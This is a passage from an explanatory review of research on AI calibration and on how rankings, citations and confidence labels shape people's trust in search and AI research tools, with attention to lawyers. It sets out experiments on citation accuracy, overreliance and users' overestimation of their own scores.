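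The problem is larger on hard questions than on average. In one test, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these probabilities with official US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
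|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability rose by 82 points between the hardest and the easiest version, while stated confidence rose by only 46. The models were therefore too confident about hard questions and not confident enough about easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. So a displayed percentage is most likely to be too high on difficult questions, where users most need a warning.

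Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score was 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. But life expectancy is an unusually favourable subject, because a model can work out the odds from published tables, and there is no such table for the odds that a model has interpreted a court decision correctly.

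*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored newer models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

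In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as people of different ages, races and genders. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. A company that instructs its research tool to act as an experienced lawyer might therefore raise the tool's stated confidence without making its answers more accurate.

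A chatbot also tends to be more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six models the same answers, either as the model's earlier reply or as a message from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. Calibration generally improved when the answer was presented as the user's, a change developers can make without retraining the model.

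The same researchers traced most of the models' miscalibration to instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, tuning increased ECE by 13 points on average, although it also made the models more accurate. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion that training on human preferences may teach models to write overly convincing explanations because people prefer detailed ones.

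A biased number can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but wording that matched their confidence helped people tell which answers were right. Users might learn that answers a tool labels "90%" are right about 75% of the time, and check any answer with a lower label. But this works only if answers with the same label are right equally often on every subject, and the hard–easy effect suggests that they won't be. A label calibrated on routine questions could make users too confident in answers to obscure ones.

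### From quiz answers to research questions

A trivia answer is either right or wrong, but an answer from a research tool may contain ten claims, cite six sources and omit an exception. A lawyer who gives it a 95% chance of being right may mean each claim or the whole answer, and those two probabilities differ more as the answer gets longer. Steyvers and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to longer, open-ended questions. A study of legal tools would have to tell lawyers exactly what to rate.

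None of the participants in these experiments risked losing a case or a client by misjudging an answer. Steyvers and colleagues paid theirs $5 or $8 for taking part. People with more at stake might think harder and become more sceptical. The screenshot experiment hints at this, because participants rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than answers about plants or physics, even though they were not going to act on the medical advice. But people might respond to higher stakes by lowering their confidence in every answer, which would reduce overestimation without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

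Banning people from looking up trivia answers also makes the task unlike research, where a user can open a cited case or search elsewhere. The ban is useful, though, because it isolates what people believe before they check, and that belief helps determine whether they check at all. Checking could make their beliefs much more accurate, but many participants in the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues did not check.

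## How rankings and citations change trust

In the quiz experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the same answers. Researchers have used the same method to test the order of search results and the citations attached to an AI answer, two cues that matter more for research tools. In a large 2024 experiment, people trusted Google's AI answers slightly more when the answers included references. Replacing one reference with a broken or irrelevant link did not detectably change their trust.

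The method is to keep the content the same, change something visible around it, and see whether trust changes. If researchers measured trust as a probability, the effect of a cue on trust would also be its effect on overestimation, because accuracy cancels out:

change in overestimation = (confidence with cue − accuracy) − (confidence without cue − accuracy) = confidence with cue − confidence without cue

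Comparing people's confidence with and without citations doesn't require anyone to mark the answers, so it can't show whether people overestimated the tool to begin with. Suppose citations raise average confidence from 60% to 65%. If half of the answers are right, overestimation grows from 10 points to 15. If 80% are right, underestimation shrinks from 20 points to 15.

The main experiments on rankings and citations recorded clicks, votes or scale ratings, so they can show that a cue raises trust but not by how many percentage points.

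### Reordering Google's results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked the eye movements and clicks of American college students as they used Google for ten search tasks. One group saw the results in their normal order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured results near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant to the task.

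*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gives click counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Twenty-two students took part, and 16 of them had usable eye-tracking recordings. Their tasks included finding the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and naming the discoverer of the first modern antibiotic. Software reordered the results before the students saw them, and none of the students suspected it. Judges who had not taken part then decided which results looked most promising.

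The table combines the normal and swapped groups. It counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Result the judges preferred | Student clicked the first | Student clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |
| No preference | 20 | 4 |

Students chose the better result in 34 of 36 cases when it was listed first, but in only 9 of 24 when it was listed second.

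Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in Google's ranking. Students may instead have stopped reading once they found a result that looked good enough. In an earlier phase of the study, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time.

The students did react when the whole page was in reverse order. They looked at more results, and the average position of the results they clicked moved from 2.7 to 4.0. But the results they clicked in the top half of the page were, on average, less relevant than those the other groups clicked there. Similarly, Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that when they placed the result people needed lower on the first page, people searched for longer and found it less often.

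Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, replicated the study in 2016 with 25 students in Germany, using the same three page orders, and got a different outcome. Position had more effect than relevance on which results the students looked at, but relevance had a much stronger effect than position on which ones they clicked. In the group that saw the results in reverse order, about half of the first clicks went to Google's top-ranked result, although it was at the bottom of the page.

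Most of these students were studying library and information science or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at searching. They also rated the relevance of the results only after each task. A student who had clicked a result and found the answer there would probably rate it highly, which could make relevance seem to have influenced the click more than it did.

A click also doesn't show that someone believes a page. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) measured clicks and trust separately in three experiments with 3,196 people. Participants saw a realistic page of search results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order. They clicked the result they would use, then rated how trustworthy one to three of the results were. They clicked results higher on the page more often but did not trust them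 more.

"In Google we trust," by Pan and colleagues, showed only that people trust Google to put relevant results first. Williams-Ceci and colleagues note that other researchers had cited it as evidence that a high rank makes information seem trustworthy.

Some of the Covid-19 pages included a false result near the top. Participants distrusted it despite its position, and it did not reduce their trust in the accurate result below. A banner that warned about unreliable sources lowered trust in the accurate results but not in the false one.

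### References in Google's AI answers

Citations are often the only visible sign of where an AI research assistant's answer came from. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how citations affect trust among 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read answers that the Google feature now called AI Overviews gave to nine questions. Five questions were policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs, vaccines and climate change.

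The researchers kept Google's wording and changed only what surrounded it. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how much they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score was the average of the five ratings, with the bias rating reversed.

The 785 people who saw clickable references gave trust scores 0.09 points higher than the 814 who saw the same text without them, after adjusting for age, education and similar factors. The effect is statistically significant but less than a tenth of the typical variation between ratings, which was about 1.2 points.

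To test whether reference quality mattered, Li and Aral prepared a second version of seven answers, each with one bad reference. The link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Everyone in the references group saw the bad version of three answers, chosen at random. They trusted those answers 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the references had added.

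The paper concludes that references increase trust even when they are invalid. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the researchers replaced only one reference per answer and didn't test how people would react to an answer with several invalid ones.

The researchers left two of Google's original answers out of this comparison because their references were already faulty. One, about government policies to fight inflation, included higher public spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the references significantly increased trust in this answer, as it did for only two other questions. This is the experiment's clearest example of citations making people more confident in a wrong answer, even though the source's title was enough to reveal the mistake.

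Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page. They also clicked more, but the count included every click on the page, even those on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. The extra time was greatest for the first few questions, when people should have been most likely to notice a bad link. Yet participants whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it about as much as those whose first links were all good. This comparison was too imprecise to rule out a 0.2-point drop in trust, which would be twice the gain from having references.

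Other cues had larger effects. Some participants saw a line stating what percentage of users had found the answer helpful. The percentage was random, so it carried no information about the answer, but people still gave scores 0.21 points lower when it was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, depending on their group.

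Software, not GPT-4, added the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and attaching the top results. For 87 participants, it instead attached pages it had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed the web address when participants moved the mouse over it.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.7 with no citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Random citations scored 0.268 points below relevant ones, which still leaves them slightly ahead of no citations:

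0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they do not report an overall test comparing random citations with no citations. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives a margin of error of about 0.2 points, which is larger than the effect. The true margin is probably wider, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

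The lower ratings for random citations are also hard to explain. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Without doing so, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one, since both appeared only as numbers. The checked answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, roughly 0.7 points below the average for relevant citations. Even if all 193 checked answers had random citations, their lower ratings would account for only a little over half of the 0.268-point gap. Some of the rest may be a chance difference between two groups of about a hundred people each.

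People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, which implies that doubt leads people to check. Finding an irrelevant source could also create doubt, but participants who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next answers any less. Their ratings of the answers they had checked did not differ significantly from ratings of answers with no citations.

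"Checking" a citation in this experiment meant seeing its web address, not reading the page, so the experiment can't show how trust changes when people read the sources. Participants with five citations were more likely to check at least one (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96), but it is also easier to touch one of five numbers with the mouse by accident.

The table compares the main effects from the two experiments on AI answers.

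| Experiment | Change | Effect on trust | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Aral | References added | +0.09 | 1.5% |
| Li and Aral | One good reference replaced with a bad one | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Relevant citations added | +0.39 | 4.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Random citations added | +0.13 (no test reported) | 1.4% |

### Do the citations support the claims?

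The harm from these effects depends partly on how often real tools cite sources that don't support their claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations of four early AI search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). They measured citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany, and citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations.

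Suppose an answer has four sentences, and three of them have one citation each. Two of the citations fully support their sentences and the third is irrelevant. Citation precision is 2/3, or 67%, and citation recall is 2/4, or 50%.

On average, 74.5% of the four search engines' citations supported the sentences they were attached to (citation precision), and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall). A reader who assumed that the citations throughout an answer backed all of it would have been wrong about nearly half of the sentences. The figures are more than three years old and do not describe current products.

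A sentence can be true even when its cited source doesn't support it, as with the misgrounded answers in the Stanford and Yale test of legal tools. A source can also support a false sentence. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage may itself be wrong, or misleading without its context, and that citations can therefore create a false sense of trust.

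Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked at whether users prefer answers with better citations. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked questions of their own and saw responses from two unnamed AI search systems side by side. They could then vote for the one they preferred. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models and analysed them with a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the odds that one response will beat another:

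log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in a feature, such as number of citations)

A positive β means that responses with more of the feature tend to win. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. The researchers normalised the differences, so this figure applies to one unit on their scale, presumably one standard deviation, and not to one extra citation. If two responses were otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in citations would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

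For about 800 conversations, a language model also compared each cited web page with the claim it accompanied. Users favoured responses with more irrelevant citations (β = 0.273) almost as strongly as those with more supporting ones (β = 0.285).

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users also preferred longer responses, which have room for more citations of both kinds. If the language model sometimes misclassified irrelevant citations as supporting ones, or the reverse, the two coefficients would be closer together than they should be.

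The votes also record which response people preferred, not how accurate they thought it was. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and many of the others, such as requests for recommendations, had no single correct answer.

Users did care which sources a response cited, however. They tended to prefer responses that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover current events. Users can see what kind of site is cited at a glance, whereas they have to read the source to check whether it supports a claim.

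### When citations are a reasonable signal

Trusting a highly ranked result or a cited answer can be reasonable. When students saw Google's results in their normal order, judges preferred the first result to the second in 36 cases and the second to the first in 20. Always clicking the first result would have been right more often than wrong, but this habit failed when researchers secretly changed the order.

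The same can be true of citations. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and adds a citation only when it finds a page that seems to support the answer. It finds one for 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones:

share of cited answers that are right = 60 / (60 + 10) ≈ 86%

share of uncited answers that are right = 10 / (10 + 20) ≈ 33%

Suppose 86% of an assistant's cited answers are right, and 33% of its uncited answers are. A user whose confidence matches those rates is well calibrated without opening any sources. If the company then changes the tool so that every answer has a citation, whether or not the page supports it, only 70% of cited answers are right. A user who is still 86% confident in cited answers now overestimates them by 16 points.

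Experiments with random or broken citations deliberately create something like the second situation. They show that citations can mislead people, but not how often this happens with real tools. That depends on how much more often cited answers are right than uncited ones, and on how much more confident people are in them. If citations in ordinary use are a strong sign of accuracy, an increase in trust of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale might be too small. But many AI research assistants cite sources in nearly every answer, so the presence of a citation does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Users would have to judge whether the source fits the claim, and the participants in these experiments showed little sign of doing that.

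Participants also had little reason to open the references. Li and Aral paid them a fixed $2.40 to rate nine answers to questions they had not chosen, and opening the references would only have lengthened the task.

These ratings cannot show how far participants overestimated the reliability of the answers. Ding and colleagues did not mark GPT-4's answers as right or wrong. Many of the questions in Li and Aral's experiment, such as whether taxing the wealthy raises or lowers revenue, have no agreed answer to mark responses against.

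## Answers and confidence with and without the tool

In an Australian experiment published in 2005, 75 clinicians answered questions about patient care, searched an online collection of medical evidence, and answered again. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50%. But more than half of the clinicians who kept a wrong answer after searching said they were confident in the evidence they had found.

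The experiments on rankings and citations measured trust but not whether that trust led people to make mistakes. To find out, researchers have to grade the answers people give with a tool's help. Some have each person answer before and after using the tool. Others give the tool to a random share of the participants and compare the groups. The first design shows which answers changed, although some might have changed anyway because people had a second chance to think. Random assignment avoids that problem, but it can't show whether a particular person would have been right without the tool.

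In one experiment using questions from a law school admission test, people also estimated their own scores and the AI's, so their overestimation can be calculated.

### Clinicians before and after searching

Westbrook, Gosling and Coiera (2005), in *The Impact of an Online Evidence System on Confidence in Decision Making*, tested 44 doctors and 31 clinical nurse consultants, who are senior specialist nurses. The participants had an average of 17 years of clinical experience, according to *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which describes the same experiment. They had 80 minutes in a university computer laboratory to answer eight questions. One was whether the evidence supports putting tympanostomy tubes, which drain the middle ear, into a child with normal hearing. (It doesn't.)

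Each clinician answered every question twice, which made 600 pairs of answers. Westbrook's companion paper on accuracy reports how they changed:

| Before searching | After searching | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 33% |
| Right | Right | 21% |
| Right | Wrong | 7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% |

The first two rows add up to 54%, slightly more than the reported 50% correct after searching, so the shares are approximate. Doctors answered 37% of questions correctly before searching and nurses 18%, but both groups reached 50% afterward.

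Before they searched, the clinicians had some idea of which answers were right. Of those with a correct answer, 56% were confident or very confident in it, compared with 34% of those with a wrong one. If we treat this as a two-level rating, the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance, is:

0.5 + (0.56 − 0.34) / 2 = 0.61

This is close to the 0.59–0.60 in the quiz experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

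After searching, clinicians with correct answers were again more confident in their evidence than those with wrong ones. But clinicians who had not known the answer beforehand were equally confident in the evidence whether it led them to a right or wrong answer, so their confidence did not indicate which answers needed rechecking. A lawyer researching an unfamiliar area of law is in much the same position.

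These ratings don't measure overestimation, partly because the clinicians were rating evidence they had read and interpreted themselves. A clinician might be right to trust an article and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The experiment had no group that answered twice without searching, so a second look at the questions may account for some of the improvement. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* describes another study in which searching helped less. In that study, 23 clinicians answered 46 questions and got 18 right before searching and 19 after. They also had a second chance to think, so their small improvement suggests that second thoughts alone don't improve answers much, although 46 questions is a small sample.

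### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Average accuracy before and after using a tool conceals both overreliance (following the tool when it is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). When an AI gives a definite answer to each question, researchers can measure the two separately:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person began wrong and the AI was right

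relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person began right and the AI was wrong

Both rates are 100% for someone who always knows whom to believe. In this invented example, a lawyer answers 100 questions, sees an AI's answer to each one, and then gives a final answer:

| Lawyer's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
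| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. The lawyer loses six right answers by ignoring the AI when it is right and six by following it when it is wrong. The rates alone make the lawyer seem much too ready to believe the AI, but they differ because the lawyer had 30 chances to make the first mistake and 10 to make the second.

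The AI improved the lawyer's score from 50 to 68, but the AI alone would have scored 70. A lawyer who copied every answer would have done slightly better, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. That lawyer may not overestimate the AI at all. If they correctly believe that the AI is right 70% of the time, and can't tell which answers are wrong, they have good reason to prefer its answers to their own, which are right 50% of the time. Low self-reliance shows that a person can't spot the tool's errors, or doesn't try to, but not how common they think those errors are.

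By a similar calculation, the clinicians corrected 45% of their wrong answers (33 of every 73) and kept 75% of their right ones (21 of every 28). These rates don't measure quite the same thing as the earlier ones, because the retrieval system returned documents rather than a single right or wrong answer. Some clinicians who stayed wrong may never have found the evidence that would have corrected them, so the 40% of answers that were wrong both times could reflect poor searching, misreading, or reluctance to change their minds.

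### AI search and ordinary search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 90 Americans either ordinary web search or an AI search tool. Participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and made five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better SUV in each pair had more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length.

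The ordinary search engine returned links from Bing. The AI tool used GPT-3.5 and answered in prose, without citations. For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a car that the AI usually got wrong, the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The AI tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

| | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
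| Average queries per choice | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the 4Runner choice | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | 4.4 | 3.1 |

AI search halved the time people took on the routine choices, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On the 4Runner choice, people using AI search were correct about half as often as those using ordinary search.

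According to the search records, 27 of the 51 people with AI search ended up with a wrong answer from the tool, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right car. Among people who made only one query, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the researchers' question, while those who got a right answer had tended to put it in their own words. So people chose correctly because their wording, or in some cases a series of narrower queries, happened to produce a correct answer, not because they caught an error. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again, although the figure was oddly small for the cargo space of a large SUV.

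At the end, both groups rated how reliable their results had been on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were almost identical, and most ratings were 4 or 5. But AI users had made fewer correct choices:

AI search: (4 × 95.3 + 47) / 5 ≈ 86%

ordinary search: (4 × 92.3 + 93) / 5 ≈ 92%

If the same rating reflects the same belief in both groups, the AI users overestimated their tool relative to the people using ordinary search. The ratings don't show whether the AI users overestimated it in absolute terms. Someone who received one wrong answer in five and rated the tool four out of five could be described as well calibrated.

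The researchers chose the 4Runner because the AI got it wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI search misleads people in ordinary use. Suppose that one choice in 20 is like the 4Runner and the tools are equally good for the rest. AI users would then make about two more wrong choices in every 100 (0.05 × 46 = 2.3) and spend roughly half the time. That might be a worthwhile tradeoff for someone comparing cars, but probably not for a lawyer checking a filing deadline.

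### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the AI's answers. This time all 120 participants used AI search, and each made three choices, the last of which was hard for the AI. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a number in red if the model, GPT-3, had assigned it a probability of 50% or less when generating it, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the same red numbers but no green ones.

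On the hard choice, 26% of people with plain text were right, compared with 58% of those who saw highlighting in both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The improvement came mainly from people who asked the AI again. Among those who began the hard task by asking the AI for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the previous choice, where the AI was right, 5 of 24 people with highlighting followed up, so they checked more often when there was an error to find.

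Highlighting had no significant effect on how reliable people thought the tool was. Average ratings were 4.1 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red only. However, people with highlighting became better at choosing which answers to doubt.

The confidence labels in *When Should I Trust This?* had much less effect than the highlighting, but participants in that study could only look at a screenshot. The highlighting marked a particular number, and people could immediately run another search.

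The experiment was also unusually favorable to highlighting. The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the hard task, so asking again usually produced the right answer. Even so, over 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car. A real tool may repeat its mistake or assign it high confidence.

### Law students' submitted work

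A tool's error harms a client only if it remains in the lawyer's finished work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in a randomised trial with upper-level law students. The students completed six legal tasks, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. They did each task with Vincent AI (a legal research tool with RAG), with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model without RAG), or without AI.

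The study included 127 students from two law schools, according to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which covered an early draft of the paper. The quality of work rose by about 10–28% on four of the six assignments with o1-preview, and by 8–15% with Vincent AI. Schwarcz and colleagues report that the tools made students 50–130% more productive on five of the assignments and seem to save as much time as older models did. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, provided free access but did not fund the study.

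Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports 11 made-up facts in the work submitted with o1-preview, three with Vincent AI, and four without AI. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) concludes that only the RAG tool improved productivity without increasing errors.

These counts are too small to support firm conclusions. If the groups submitted equal amounts of work and each error was independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about one time in eight. The difference between three and four is not meaningful. Searching a legal database plausibly reduces invention, and the 2024 test of legal tools is consistent with this, but this trial adds only modest evidence.

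Although work done with Vincent AI contained few invented facts, Law360 reports that the tool did little to improve accuracy scores on any assignment and lowered them on one.

We can't compare these counts with the hallucination rates of 17–33% from the 2024 test, which counted errors in the tools' raw answers. The students could correct or discard the AI's answers, so a low count in the finished work might come from a reliable tool or from careful students. For the same reason, the trial measures the consequences of relying on the tools, not what the students believed about them.

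In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks, and the students correctly guessed which tasks it helped with most. Their paper, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, with the largest gains going to the weakest students. Knowing where a tool helps most is enough for deciding when to use it, and is easier than knowing how often it is right.

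*Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's discussion of Schwarcz's later research, reports that students who were stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. Possible reasons are tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the AI. This resembles low self-reliance, because these students began with good work and let the AI make it worse.

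### Estimating one's own score

In the first study of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each question. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per question. They rated their confidence in every answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had got right and how many ChatGPT would have got right on its own.

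The second study had 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without it. The researchers told both groups they could earn a 50-pence bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: own score with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 1: ChatGPT's score on its own | 13.65 | 17.74 | 4.09 |
| Study 2: own score with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
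| Study 2: own score without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT clearly improved scores, from just under half the questions right without it to about two-thirds with it. But people who used it overestimated their scores by 3.5 to 3.8 questions out of 20, or 18–19 percentage points, and the bonus did not make their estimates more realistic.

Participants also overestimated how much the AI had helped. In the first study, they thought they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, so they credited it with nearly five extra questions. The real benefit was about 3.5 questions, based on a comparison with 3,543 people who had averaged 9.45 on the same test without AI in an earlier study.

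Participants' confidence in an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. In the first study, confidence averaged 82% for right answers and 77% for wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62. People who said they understood AI technology well overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, and in the second study they were also a little worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants rated their own understanding in a questionnaire, so these ratings may partly reflect how highly people rate themselves in general.

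Aalto University announced the research under the headline *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which is a stronger claim than the second study supports. In that study, the group without AI overestimated its scores by 3.91 questions and had an AUC of 0.61, compared with 3.82 questions and 0.62 for the group with AI. In the first study, AI users seemed more biased than people without AI, but that comparison used participants from the earlier study. The second study recruited both groups together, so it is the better test. It suggests that people overestimate themselves on these questions with or without ChatGPT, and that using AI raised their actual and estimated scores by about the same amount.

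Some participants may have relied on ChatGPT too little. In the first study, the 53 people who said they used it only to check answers they had worked out themselves averaged 10.5, compared with 13.0 for the 145 who mostly accepted what it told them. This is weak evidence, because the group scores aren't quite consistent with the overall average, and Fernandes and colleagues saw no effect of people's approach on their performance. But ChatGPT was better at the test than the participants were, so working independently and then checking with it may have led to fewer right answers, even though it sounds like good practice.

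### Overestimating the tool and overestimating oneself

A person's score with AI depends on how good the AI is and on what the person does with its answers:

assisted accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the AI's accuracy, k is the share of its right answers where the person also ends up with the right answer, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones. Someone can overestimate their assisted accuracy by misjudging any of the three.

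Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time. One lawyer knows this but expects to correct two-thirds of its errors, which would make 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 90% of the final answers right. The lawyer catches none of the errors, so only 70% are right. A second lawyer thinks the tool is right 90% of the time, accepts everything, and also ends up with 70% right. Both overestimate the accuracy of their final answers by 20 points, but only the second overestimates the accuracy of the tool.

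The two lawyers need different remedies. Publishing the tool's error rate would correct the second lawyer's mistake, but the first would learn nothing new from it. The first would benefit more from a test with planted errors that showed how many they miss. Many lawyers may be closer to the first type. Those who told Thomson Reuters that they would never rely on an AI answer without checking it evidently knew that the tool could be wrong, but they might still have overestimated how many errors their checking would catch.

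Participants in the first LSAT study thought, on average, that ChatGPT alone would get 89% of the questions right and that they had got 82% right with its help. The actual figures were 68% and 65%. They correctly thought they had done a little worse than ChatGPT would have done alone, so their overestimate of their own scores fits with their overestimate of the tool, not with a belief that they had improved on its answers.

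This is one of the few direct measurements of how far people overestimate an AI tool (about 20 percentage points), but it has some flaws. The estimates of ChatGPT's score vary more than numbers between 0 and 20 can, so a few participants must have entered values outside that range. This probably didn't distort the average much, because the two performance groups that showed no sign of such entries averaged about 17.8. ChatGPT's actual score comes from 100 runs by the researchers, not from the answers participants saw. LSAT questions also have five options and need no outside sources, so the figure may not apply to legal research.

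It is also unclear how much of the 20-point gap is due to AI. People in the second study who had no tool overestimated the accuracy of their own answers by the same amount. Perhaps the wrong options in these questions are persuasive, and people who find one convincing will believe it whether they or ChatGPT chose it. Researchers who find a gap between belief and accuracy among a tool's users therefore need a comparison group without the tool before they can attribute the gap to it.

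People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI, predicted their scores on a final six-question test. All five groups did better than they had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions, or about 16 percentage points, and the group that had AI but no additional feedback or rewards underestimated its score by 0.53 questions, or about 9 points. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it, again without a significant difference between the groups. These participants were therefore better at recognising their own right answers than the LSAT participants were, even though they underestimated their total scores.

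## Surveys and court records as evidence of overestimation

In October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters reported that 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news had at least one significant fault. Separate BBC research published at the same time found that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The journalists' report calls this trust "misplaced confidence".

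Other writers make the same argument from court records. By November 2026, courts had issued more than 2,000 decisions about documents containing material that AI had made up. Surveys and court records cover many more people than the experiments, and the court cases involve real work and penalties. Both show that some people rely too much on AI answers, but neither measures how far users overestimate the tools' reliability.

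### The news audit and the trust survey

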